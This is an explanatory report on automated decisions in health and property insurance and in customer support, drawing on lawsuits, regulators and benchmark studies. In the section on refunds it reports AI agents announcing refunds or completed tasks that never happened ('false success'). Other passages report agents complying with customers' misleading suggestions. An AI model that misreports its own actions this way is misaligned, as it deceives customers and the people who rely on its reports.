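eviCore, which Cigna owns, reviews prior authorization requests for more than 100 insurers, whose plans cover about 100 million people. In October 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the software that handles a request first. It uses the details entered by the doctor's office to estimate the chance that the request will win approval. Requests that score above a cut-off receive approval at once. The others go to nurses and doctors, who apply eviCore's medical guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a denial.

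Five former employees said that eviCore could move the cut-off, which some insiders called "the dial." For example, it could review everything that scored below 75% or everything that scored below 95%.

To illustrate the effect, suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 500 score 98%, 250 score 90%, 150 score 80% and 100 score 60%. If the scores are accurate, reviewers would deny 2% of the first group, 10% of the second, 20% of the third and 40% of the last.

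| Cut-off | Approved at once | Sent to review | Approved after review | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 900 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 85% | 750 | 250 | 180 | 70 |
| 95% | 500 | 500 | 405 | 95 |

Raising the cut-off from 75% to 95% more than doubles the denials, even though the patients, guidelines and reviewers stay the same. It also makes 345 more people wait for a review that ends in approval. Reviewers deny a smaller share of the extra requests, 55 of 400 compared with 40 of the first 100.

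The score predicts what reviewers will decide, and reviewers can be wrong, so it can't show whether those 55 patients were treated unfairly. If the guidelines are sound and reviewers apply them well, the lower cut-off was letting through 55 requests that the insurer had no duty to pay for. But if the guidelines are out of date, or reviewers refuse requests over missing paperwork, the higher cut-off exposes more patients to those faults. Medical societies have complained for years that eviCore's guidelines are rigid or outdated, and a federal audit in 2018 linked out-of-date cancer guidelines to inappropriate denials for 30 patients.

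Cigna, replying for eviCore, said that it uses algorithms in some clinical programs "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork. eviCore says it bases decisions solely on its guidelines and does not interpret them differently for different clients. The former employees' account could still be true, since moving the cut-off changes how many requests are reviewed against the guidelines without changing the guidelines themselves. One former employee said Aetna and Cigna asked for "high touch" plans that sent more cases to review. Aetna did not directly say whether it had done so, but said it never automates denials based on medical necessity. Former employees also said that eviCore sometimes moved the cut-off without telling clients when its savings looked too small, and loosened it when doctors or employers complained. Some of eviCore's contracts reward lower spending.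 Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to break any rule, though he doubted that such contracts allow an objective evaluation.

No published data show how far eviCore has moved the cut-off or how many denials followed. In Arkansas, which requires companies to publish their denial rates, eviCore has refused almost 20% of requests in full or in part since 2021, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans nationally in 2022. eviCore specializes in expensive scans and procedures, so its rate would probably be higher wherever it set the cut-off. Denial rates also don't count requests that doctors stop making. In Vermont's Medicaid program, requests for heart imaging and related services fell by 38% in just over a year under eviCore's review. An eviCore executive attributed such declines to doctors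 making fewer inappropriate requests once they know someone is checking, but doctors say colleagues give up on legitimate requests.

### Language models that read the record

A language model can read a doctor's notes, so the reason for a medical test doesn't have to be reduced to a code. Researchers have begun to measure how well such models apply coverage rules, and the results depend heavily on how much of an insurer's work the evaluation includes.

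Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) tested the coverage decision on its own in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*. They took South Korea's national coverage rules for 74 drug regimens for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer, and wrote three invented cases for each regimen: a patient who qualified, one who did not, and one whose file lacked a fact needed to decide. Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received the official rules and a short list of facts about each patient. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% to 88.7%. The models recognized 93.2% to 98.6% of the patients who qualified, so each model missed between one and five of the 74.

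The models did much worse when a fact was missing, correctly withholding judgment in only 44.6% to 70.3% of those cases. Nearly all of the mistakes favored the patient. Depending on the model, 28.4% to 50% of the incomplete cases were judged eligible, and no more than 5.4% ineligible. In 196 of the 235 errors across all the models, the model assumed something the file did not state. Instructing the models to check each condition step by step made no significant difference. The cases were tidy lists of facts, so the study did not test whether a model can find the relevant sentence in hundreds of faxed pages.

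*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents on the whole process, from intake to decision, in a simulator with 20 healthcare applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents. In the insurer's tasks, an agent had to take in a request, find the right policy, act as nurse and physician reviewer in turn, and issue a decision. The best of 30 configurations completed 41.3% of these tasks. A task counted as complete only if the final record passed a set of fixed checks and a language model's grading of the written work. An agent could therefore make the correct coverage decision and still fail because of a flawed review note, so the 41.3% does not measure how often agents decided correctly.

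*When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) reports a rerun of the same 75 public tasks on a newer model, Anthropic's Opus 5, with added software to guide the agent. The agent succeeded in 18 of the 25 tasks (72%) that involve preparing and submitting a request for a hospital or doctor, compared with 29.3% for the best configuration in the original study. Results on the insurer's side did not improve. The agent succeeded in 9 of 25 tasks (36%), compared with 41.3% earlier, though with so few tasks the difference could be chance.

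Evidence from real requests comes mainly from vendors. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) studied their own company's product, which combines language models with fixed logic and can only recommend approval or pass a request to a person. Its output differed from trained nurses' decisions in about 6% of 7,166 cases under 27 medical guidelines. Error rates were nearly the same for women and men, younger and older adults, and patients with different types of insurance. The result for race was inconclusive because only 920 files recorded it.

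The 6% includes two kinds of error. The system can approve a request that the nurse would have sent on, so the insurer may pay for care it did not owe, or it can send on a request that the nurse would have approved, which makes a patient wait. Because the nurses' decisions are treated as correct, a system that copied an overly strict nurse would score well.

Similar models could be used to check insurers' decisions. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) assembled laws, policies and medical guidance. It also tested models that predict the outcome of appeals, using 9,745 appeal records, 4,393 of which ended with the denial overturned. Its suggested users include regulators and patients without expert help. It warns that a wrong prediction could persuade a patient not to file an appeal that would have succeeded.

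### Automating approvals but not denials

Anterior, Aetna and most of the plans and states that MACPAC interviewed let software approve requests but leave denials to a person. The main argument for this division is that a wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment, and the company may never learn of the mistake because few patients appeal. After a wrongful approval, the insurer or employer pays for the service, but either can audit approvals later and correct the rule.

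Approval and denial also require different information. In Humpherys and Jones's example, suppose the insurer knows only that reflux and muscle pain account for 70% of the probability, and that the unlisted causes carry risks between 10% and 50%. The patient's risk is then between 3.1% and 15.1%. Both figures exceed 2%, so the software can approve the scan without identifying the other causes. On the same assumptions, approval is safe whenever the unlisted causes make up at least 19% of the probability. Denial would be safe only if they made up less than about 4%, because one of them could be as deadly as a torn artery. Between 4% and 19%, the software lacks the information to decide, and a person should review the file.

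Approving requests without review also has drawbacks, because some of the tests and operations doctors order are useless or harmful, and unnecessary spending raises premiums. A model that fills gaps in a file with favorable assumptions, as in the Korean results, would approve many requests that lack the required evidence. An insurer that discovered this might raise the cut-off for everyone.

A larger objection is that approval-only software can still increase denials. eviCore's system cannot deny a request, but its setting determines how many people's requests go to a reviewer who can. Denials also rose in early testing of UnitedHealthcare's 2021 sorting model. PxDx is also approval-only on paper, since the software pays matching claims and a doctor signs every denial. But if the doctor signs 50 denials at a time without opening a file, the software is in practice denying every claim it does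 not approve.

The protection therefore depends on what happens to the remaining requests. Humpherys and Jones recommend that insurers fix the diagnoses, risk figures and threshold in advance, so that outsiders can audit a decision. For a score like eviCore's, the equivalent would be a dated record of each client's cut-off. An auditor could then tell whether a patient's request went to review because of something in her file or because someone had recently changed the cut-off.

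## Automated decisions on home, motor and injury claims

A cut-off like eviCore's can also delay a claim for a leaking roof or a wrecked car. Home and motor insurers often accept that they owe something, so disputes tend to be about how long the customer waits and how much the insurer pays. Fraud scores affect the wait, while photo-based damage estimates and programs that value injuries affect the amount.

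### Fraud scores and honest claimants

A fraud model scores each new claim on details such as its size, the customer's earlier claims and the wording of the description. The insurer can pay low-scoring claims quickly and send high-scoring ones to an employee, who may ask for receipts, inspect the damage or interview the customer. State Farm, the largest US home insurer, has disclosed that it licenses a system that searches the text of claims for signs of fraud, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* of two Illinois homeowners, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn (not the UnitedHealth complaint of the same name).

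Because most claims are honest, even a fairly accurate fraud model can flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent, and its model catches 80% of the fraud but also flags 5% of honest claims. The model would flag 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
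| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

About three in four of the flagged claimants are honest. The probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, s is the share of fraudulent claims the model flags, and f is the share of honest claims it flags. Here that is 0.016 / 0.065, or about 25%. For half the flags to be correct, the model could flag only about 1.6% of honest claims.

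The model is still useful to the insurer. A flagged claim is 12 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average claim, and investigators have 650 files to check instead of 10,000. The harm to the 490 honest people who are flagged depends on what the insurer does next. A short phone call is a minor inconvenience, but three months of requests for documents can leave a family living under a damaged roof.

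An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. The model in the example, with its 5% error rate, could wrongly flag 4% of honest claims from four-fifths of customers and 9% from the rest. Such differences can arise between racial groups even when the model has no data on race, because it can use details that correlate with race, such as zip code.

Investigations can then make the difference look justified. Suppose two neighborhoods each file 1,000 claims, including 20 fraudulent ones. If the insurer investigates 200 randomly chosen claims in one and 100 in the other, it will find about four frauds in the first and two in the second. A model trained on those results would predict twice as much fraud in the first neighborhood and send investigators there more often. As the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, told state regulators, "You can't find fraud in a claim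 you don't investigate." An insurer can reduce the problem by investigating a small random sample of all claims and training the model on those results.

### Huskey v. State Farm

Huskey and Wynn, who are Black, allege that this kind of sorting delayed their claims. Hail damaged Huskey's roof in June 2021. She says State Farm's adjuster refused to inspect the outside of the roof, and that after almost four months and many calls the company agreed to pay only for interior repairs. In March 2022 a storm tore the roof covering off Wynn's townhouse and the three attached to it. Wynn and a white neighbor, also a State Farm customer, filed claims on the same day for similar damage. Wynn says State Farm took about three months longer on her claim, required more documents and inspections, and covered less of the work.

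Their suit also relies on a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov of State Farm home insurance customers in six Midwestern states.

| Customers' experience | White respondents (648) | Black respondents (151) |
|---|---|---|
| Received payment within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Had to supply extra paperwork | 46% | 64% |
| Needed three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

The evidence is strongest for the gap in paperwork. If the respondents were a random sample, the true gap would probably be between 9 and 27 percentage points. The gap in payment speed is less certain and could be from about 1 to 17 points. For the number of contacts, the complaint reports only that chance would produce such a gap less than 10% of the time, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The survey also covered how each claim ended, but the complaint reports no racial difference in outcomes.

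State Farm objected to the way the survey grouped its answers and to the possible lack of controls for factors other than race. The second objection matters because Black and white customers might differ in the age of their roofs, the kind of damage or the size of their claims, any of which could affect handling time. Even a gap that remained after controlling for these differences could come from human adjusters rather than a program, and it was allegedly an employee who declined to inspect Huskey's roof.

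The complaint attributes the gap to software that separates "no touch" and "low touch" claims, which State Farm pays almost at once, from "high touch" claims. It names products from Salesforce and Duck Creek Technologies, but alleges only "on information and belief" that State Farm uses these or similar tools to decide how closely to examine home claims. State Farm said in its motion to dismiss that the homeowners had pointed to an "unspecified combination" of tools. In Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag*, a spokesman said the company was committed to paying what it owes "promptly and courteously."

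The homeowners sued under the Fair Housing Act, a federal law against housing discrimination. They allege disparate impact, the theory that a policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois allowed part of the case to continue (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2023). She held that the homeowners had plausibly alleged a statistical disparity, a specific policy (the use of algorithms to process claims) and a connection between the two. At that stage the court had to accept their factual allegations as true, so it did not find that State Farm had discriminated.

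The surviving claim concerns discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home, which earlier rulings had interpreted to include property insurance. Kendall dismissed a claim that State Farm had made the homes "unavailable," because neither woman had adequately alleged that its delays forced her to leave. She also dismissed a claim under a section on real estate transactions that does not cover insurers. Huskey could not seek an order changing State Farm's future conduct because she was no longer a customer. State Farm also invoked the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which stops general federal laws from interfering with state insurance regulation. Kendall found no conflict with Illinois law, which also bans racial discrimination by insurers, but left State Farm free to raise the defense again.

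In February 2024, a magistrate judge wrote that neither the homeowners nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure," according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. The judge told the parties to identify the tools first and postponed the exchange of claims data for the whole proposed class. In April, the court paused subpoenas to seven outside companies, including Salesforce and Duck Creek. In January 2025, it granted State Farm a protective order and denied the homeowners' request to compel more disclosure. As of February 2026, more than three years after the suit began, the parties were still gathering evidence and the court had not certified a class.

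Mahon Scoles, a law professor, argues in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2026) that fears of secret algorithms escaping court scrutiny are overstated. She finds that judges often order companies to hand over information about their algorithms, and even the algorithms themselves, when plaintiffs explain why they need it. She thinks it is harder for plaintiffs to reach that stage, because some federal appeals courts require them to show at the outset that the policy, and not existing demographic patterns, caused the disparity. She knows of no plaintiff who has met that test. She expects the Supreme Court to narrow disparate-impact claims if it takes up the question.

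Claims data could settle much of the factual dispute in Huskey. If State Farm does score claims, analysts could compare Black and white customers with similar damage to see whether the gap appears in the scores or only after an adjuster takes over. They could also check how often investigations of flagged claims found fraud. State Farm has said it would defend any disparity by showing a business justification. The homeowners would then have to propose a less discriminatory way to achieve the same purpose.

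### Photographs and the value of a wrecked car

An insurer can estimate damage from photographs of the car or house that the customer uploads. For a car, an image model identifies the damaged parts and classifies each as needing repair or replacement. The program then looks up prices and labor times to calculate the total cost. The insurer can pay that amount, have an employee check it, or treat the car as a total loss if repairs would cost too much relative to its value.

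Estimates made from photographs can miss hidden damage. A program might price a cracked bumper at $900 and leave out $1,400 of damage to the sensor and bracket behind it. A repair shop would usually find the damage and ask the insurer for more money, but a customer who takes the $900 and postpones the repair may not discover the shortfall for months. There are few independent comparisons of photo estimates with final repair bills, so it is hard to know how often this happens or whether human estimators do better.

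Court cases provide more evidence about the next step, valuing a car that is beyond repair. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Appeal in Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2025) describes how State Farm calculated some payments in Tennessee with data from another company, Audatex. The method included a "typical negotiation adjustment," which lowers the value because buyers often pay less than the asking price. If similar cars are on sale for $12,000, a 5% adjustment would cut the payment by $600. Few people would hire a lawyer over $600, but the same cut for 90,000 owners would total $54 million.

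About 90,000 owners of totaled cars tried to sue State Farm as a group. In April 2026 the full Sixth Circuit appeals court ruled 10 to 7 that they could not, because State Farm was entitled to show that it had paid individual owners a fair price (Bloomberg Law, *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action*, 2026). Five other federal appeals courts had already blocked similar class actions (Bongat, *State Farm beats 90,000-member class action over total-loss car valuations*, 2026). In September a federal judge also refused to let New Jersey drivers sue GEICO as a class over payments for totaled cars (Simpson, *GEICO Avoids Class Action Over Totaled Vehicle Payouts in New Jersey*, 2026).

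The Sixth Circuit ruled on who may sue together and did not decide whether the adjustment was fair. Some groups have won their cases. Law360's *State Farm Says Insureds' $7M Fee Bid Ignores Case Losses* reports that State Farm was found liable in two Seattle class actions for underpaying customers for totaled vehicles.

### Colossus and the price of an injury

The dispute over Colossus, a program that suggests injury settlements, is much older. According to *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), a report for the Consumer Federation of America, an Australian state insurer commissioned the program in the late 1980s to reduce its payments. Romano had been Allstate's chief expert on Colossus. Allstate began using it in the mid-1990s, mostly for claims by people hurt in car accidents. Many were people Allstate's customers had injured, rather than customers themselves.

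The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) includes regulators' account of how the program Colossus worked. An adjuster entered the injuries, treatment and expected recovery. Colossus applied about 10,000 fixed rules to assign the injury severity points, then converted the points into a dollar range for "general damages," such as pain. The adjuster also entered medical bills, lost wages and the claimant's share of the blame. Colossus added the bills and wages to the general damages, then reduced the total by the claimant's share of the blame. If it put general damages at up to $8,000 and the bills were $5,000, it would recommend up to $10,400 for someone who was 20% at fault.

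The conversion from points to dollars was the most contentious part. Allstate updated, or "tuned," it every 12 to 18 months using recent settlements in each of 119 regions. Romano and Hunter explain that an insurer could reduce the values by 20%, which would lower the recommendation in the example to $9,120. The insurer could also leave expensive settlements and jury awards out of the data, or train adjusters to choose codes for milder injuries.

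They describe another problem that can arise without deliberate manipulation. The aim of tuning was to set the top of the recommended range at what the insurer had been paying, and the bottom was usually 20% lower. If adjusters settled in the middle of the range, they would pay 10% less than the top, and that lower figure would become the new top at the next tuning. After three rounds, the $8,000 maximum would fall to about $5,800. In practice, inflation and claimants who reject low offers would push payments up, so the example illustrates a risk and doesn't show what Allstate did.

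State regulators opened an examination in 2009. They reviewed more than a million pages, interviewed over 40 current and former claims employees, and obtained data on nearly two million injury claims. A New York official called the program a "black box to regulators" but said the examination had found no systemic underpayment, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2010). The same official said regional managers had too much freedom to tune the program, according to CLM, an association of claims professionals. The agreement states that regulators found no improper tuning but wanted closer management oversight.

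Insurance Journal (2010) reported that Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states. The money was for training examiners to review claims software and for the lead regulators' expenses, not for claimants. Allstate also had to audit its tuning of the claims program Colossus and tell claimants that it might use the program. It could not reward staff for settling above or below the program's figure. Regulators decided not to review individual claim files, so their conclusion does not show whether any particular person received a fair amount.

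In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, attorneys at Cohen Ziffer advise policyholders to ask for an AI tool's training data, because evidence that an insurer used software to optimize payouts could support a claim of bad faith.

### Payment without an adjuster

Duck Creek markets its software for "no-touch" claims, which need no employee. Insurers justify such systems by arguing that most customers are honest and need money quickly. In the fraud example, the insurer could pay 95% of honest claimants without an investigation, leaving its staff free for complicated losses. After a storm, fast payment lets a family fix a roof before the next rain. Huskey and Wynn both blame the delay for further damage to their homes, which supports this argument. The regulators who examined Allstate also accepted that claims software can make decisions more objective and efficient.

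Fast payment benefits customers only if the amount is about right. A customer who needs a car to get to work may accept $1,500 today even if a careful inspection would have produced $2,300 in two weeks. To know whether automation helps, researchers would have to compare the days to payment, amounts, later corrections and complaints for similar claims handled with and without an adjuster.

There is much less public evidence of that kind here than in health insurance. Most of what is known about the results of insurers' no-touch systems in 2025 and 2026 comes from the companies that sell or use them. Home and motor insurers seldom publish their claims rules or results, and there is no equivalent of the Senate's company-by-company denial rates for post-acute care. US home and motor customers also usually lack the external review that produces overturn rates in health insurance.

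Underpayment lawsuits do not by themselves show whether an algorithm affected claim payments, because an insurer can underpay with or without software. In July 2025 a federal court let nearly 200,000 California homeowners sue State Farm as a class over alleged underpayment (Patti, 2025, *Calif. Homeowners Win Cert. In State Farm Underpayment Suit*). In December 2026 the company settled more than 900 Oklahoma lawsuits from homeowners who said it had not adequately repaired or replaced their storm-damaged roofs (Hand, 2026, *State Farm settles more than 900 lawsuits in Oklahoma*). Neither the class ruling nor the settlement establishes that an algorithm affected what those homeowners received.

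## How support systems sort, answer and deflect requests

A homeowner waiting for a late insurance payment will probably contact the company, and the first reply may come from software. The request goes through the same steps as the missing-parcel complaint in the first section, and each step can fail. Some companies send the software's answer straight to the customer, while others show it to an employee as a suggestion.

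### Sorting by topic and urgency

A classifier, the program that sorts tickets, learns from old tickets that employees have labeled. It works well when the wording of a message shows how serious the problem is, but often the wording doesn't show this. A customer who writes "my package still isn't here" may be waiting for a novel or for insulin, and only the order record shows which.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 tickets, of which 200 are urgent, and its classifier identifies 90% of the urgent ones. The classifier sends those 180 to the fast queue and leaves the other 20 in the slow one. If staff answer the fast queue in one hour and the slow queue in 48, 20 people with urgent problems wait two days. The average wait for an urgent ticket is still only 5.7 hours, which may look acceptable in a monthly report.

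These people are also hard to see in the usual accuracy figure. If the classifier also marks 300 ordinary tickets as urgent, it labels 96.8% of all tickets correctly. A program that labeled every ticket "not urgent" would score 98% and miss all 200 urgent ones. The company needs to know what share of urgent tickets the classifier finds, which is hard to measure because the 20 it missed are among 9,520 tickets in the slow queue. An employee who read 500 of those at random would have about a one-in-three chance of finding no urgent tickets. The employee would probably find more by reading tickets that scored just below the cut-off or whose senders wrote again. Lowering the cut-off would also catch some of the 20, but it would put more ordinary tickets in the fast queue and slow it down.

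### Finding the policy and writing the answer

A general-purpose language model is not a reliable source for one company's refund rules, so the system searches the company's help pages and internal procedures and gives the model the passages it finds. The search may return the wrong page, or the model may misapply the right one or fill a gap with a rule that doesn't exist. An invented policy reads like a real one, as a passenger found when Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement fares.

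Shi, Zytek and colleagues tested this step with an imaginary bank in *τ-Knowledge* (2026). An automated agent with access to 698 documents on products and procedures had to help simulated customers with 97 tasks, such as replacing a card or disputing a transaction. It passed a task only if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's policy and the card's history require the agent to cancel it.

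The best configuration passed 25.5% of the 97 tasks on a single attempt. Because customers with the same problem should get the same treatment, the researchers ran each task four times and counted how many an agent passed every time. The best result was 13 tasks, or 13.4%. If every attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, an agent would pass all four on only about 0.4% of tasks, so success was concentrated in a few tasks that the agent handled consistently. A company could run such a test on its own requests and let the software answer only the types it gets right every time.

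Better search would solve only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the models exactly the documents each task required, the best score rose to 39.7% on one attempt and 26.8% on all four attempts. Many agents made unsupported assumptions when a request was vague. Some carried out requests in the order the customer mentioned them, even though the order can matter, because the bank automatically rejects a credit limit increase while a dispute is open. Others believed whatever the customer told them. In one task, the customer claimed that the bank had approved all the disputes, and many agents credited the money without checking, although the bank's system showed a dispute still under review.

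Newer models do considerably better. In December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score, 51.3%, on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a version of the same test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. That is about twice the best score from March, but the model still failed nearly half the tasks. The score also does not measure how many tasks the model would pass four times in a row.

Models score much higher on τ²-bench, an older and simpler test with a simulated airline, retailer and telecom company. *XYEval* (2026) measured how far those scores fall when the customer makes a misleading suggestion. The table gives its results for three of the five models tested, first without the suggestion and then with it.

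| Simulated company | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 86.0% to 64.0% | 90.0% to 52.0% | 84.0% to 44.0% |
| Retailer | 88.6% to 79.0% | 89.5% to 78.1% | 85.1% to 58.8% |
| Telecom | 93.0% to 94.7% | 87.7% to 76.3% | 97.4% to 94.7% |

Real customers often suggest the wrong fix because they know what has gone wrong for them but not how the company's systems work. Someone who asks to cancel an order and place it again may only need to change the delivery address, and may lose a discount if the software carries out the request.

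### Refunds and other actions

Software that can act on a customer's account can also report actions it never completed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success" and gives the example of an airline agent that announces a $686 refund that the database has no record of. The paper examines 9,876 τ²-bench conversations by models from eight families. The agents failed about 22% of the airline and retail tasks. They told the customer the job was done in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, or about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations.

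In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures ended this way. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the result independently. Advani thinks such checks may prevent false reports, but one domain isn't enough to show that they caused the difference.

Advani had five language models review the conversations and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, because they took confident wording as evidence that the agent had finished the task. A much simpler program, trained on the words in the conversations, scored 0.83. A company can also check its payment records before announcing a refund. This would catch a missing refund, but not one that the company's policy forbids.

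An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way, for example by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it. *CXBench* (2026), a test built around regulated customer service, therefore scores procedure separately from outcome. Cao and colleagues, cited by Advani, found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the conversations that an earlier version of the airline and retail test had counted as successes. Some of these violations would matter little to the customer, but an agent that skips an identity check for the account holder may also skip it for a thief.

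### When a person takes over

Customers can get stuck when a support bot misinterprets their request and they have no working way to reach a person. The bot may show the same menu after every message, or offer a transfer when no employee is on duty. Even when customers can reach a person, the timing of the transfer seems to affect how well it works.

The best evidence comes from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform. In August 2024 Alibaba randomly assigned 302 support workers to supervise an automated agent, while 345 others worked without it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the resulting 680,676 chats. Alibaba let the agent handle only standardized problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats. Each of these chats had a designated worker who could take over at any time and remained responsible for the result.

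Chats about the standardized problems became 16.8% shorter, but customers' ratings of them fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days did not change significantly. The same workers had more time for their other chats, where ratings rose by 0.09 points. Across all chats, service became 3.2% faster with no significant change in quality.

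The researchers then grouped the 11,069 chats that the software had started according to how they ended, and compared each group with similar chats that only people had handled.

| Who finished the chat, and why | Share of chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software, without help | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower | No significant change |
| A worker, after an alert that the problem was too hard for the software | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
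| A worker who stepped in before any alert | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) |
| A worker, after an alert that the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |

Even for problems that Alibaba had selected as suitable for automation, a person had to finish 65% of the chats. Workers could rescue a chat when the problem was technical, but had less success once the customer was annoyed. Alerts about frustration tended to come late, and workers who responded to them wrote fewer messages and proposed fewer solutions than workers in the other groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that these workers saw little hope of repairing the conversation.

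These comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomized result. The researchers matched chats on problem type and on customer and worker characteristics, but grouped the automated chats by how the conversations went. Customers who had become frustrated would probably give low ratings no matter who served them, and the software probably finished the easiest chats alone. Workers may also have put in less effort, because Alibaba's quality bonus did not apply to the standardized chats. But the same pay rules covered the technical transfers, where ratings held up.

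### Deflection and resolution

The most common measure of automated support is the deflection rate, the share of requests that never reach a human agent. If 1,000 customers contact a company and 600 of them deal only with its bot, the rate is 60 percent.

| What happened | Customers | What the company can see at first |
|---|---|---|
| The bot solved the problem | 400 | The chat ended without an employee |
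| The customer gave up | 120 | The chat ended without an employee |
| The customer left with a wrong answer | 80 | The chat ended without an employee |
| An employee took over | 400 | A transfer, then the employee's notes |

A company can truthfully report a deflection rate of 60% even if its bot solved the problem for only 40% of customers. In that case, a third of the deflected customers left without a solution.

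Some of the 200 unsolved cases will show up later. If 30 of the customers who gave up and 40 of those with wrong answers come back within a week, the company can subtract them and report 53%. It will still miss anyone who calls from an unrecognized number, asks their bank to reverse the charge, or accepts the loss. It may also count a returning customer as a new contact if the system has already closed the old ticket. Customers with wrong answers are the hardest to detect because they think they have been helped and may give the bot five stars.

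Another weakness of ratings is that most customers don't leave one. In the Taobao trial, customers rated 17% of chats. A company can count repeat contacts for every customer it recognizes, but a high number may not be the bot's fault. Customers returned about the same problem after 43% of the Taobao chats, and people handled nearly all of those chats. The company therefore has to compare the bot's rate with the rate for similar requests that employees handled.

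The company could also contact a random sample of the 600 customers and check the answers they received against its policies and their accounts. With 200 replies, it could estimate that the bot solved the problem for 36% to 44% of all 1,000 customers, if the people who reply are typical of the 600.

### Helping an employee and replacing one

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the most widely cited study of AI in customer support, covers 5,172 support agents for a large American company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and they answered small-business owners' technical questions by chat. An assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, gave the agents suggested replies and links to technical documents, which they could use, edit or ignore.

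The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour, an increase of 0.3 from about two. The gain was mainly in speed, as chats were 3.7 minutes shorter on average and agents handled more of them at once. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction stayed the same.

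Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, solving about 30% more problems per hour. The assistant had learned from past conversations, with extra weight on those of top performers, and seems to have passed on some of their habits. Weaker agents began to write more like strong ones and kept some of their improvement when the software was down. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations declined a little. Managers chose when each agent got access and could have favored stronger ones, but productivity gains were similar in a small randomized pilot.

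Alibaba ran a larger randomized trial of the same idea in early 2024, with 5,940 agents who had less than a year's experience. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that access to AI suggestions shortened chats by 1.1% and raised ratings by 0.04 points. It had no significant effect on whether customers came back with the same problem within three days. These averages are small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Among the top fifth of agents, using the suggestions lowered ratings and led to more repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues think the suggestions disrupted these agents' routine, because the agents spent longer in other chats before returning to each customer.

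These results don't show what will happen if a company removes the employee. An employee can ignore a wrong suggestion and lose only a few seconds, but in an automated chat the same text goes to the customer. The assistant in the American study also made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a subject, because a person was there to answer. At Alibaba, ratings rose slightly when software advised workers and fell by ten times as much when it replaced them in the conversation. The trials involved different software and kinds of requests, so the employee's role may not explain the whole difference.

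### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and L'Oréal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Klarna, customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries.

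The fall in repeat inquiries is the most relevant of these figures, because customers who give up can inflate the share of chats that a bot handles. But Klarna did not publish a comparison with similar requests handled by people. Without one, the two-minute figure is also hard to interpret, because the assistant may have received the simplest requests.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting support workers again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, and said in November 2025 that the software was doing the work of 853 agents. *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 employees"; Chum, 2026), a Polish article, reports that the company found it needed experts for complicated cases. The 700 in the headline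 was Klarna's estimate of workload, not a count of layoffs. Klarna has since extended its use of AI beyond support. *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a Klarna press release from November, announces a personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage, initially with a waiting list.

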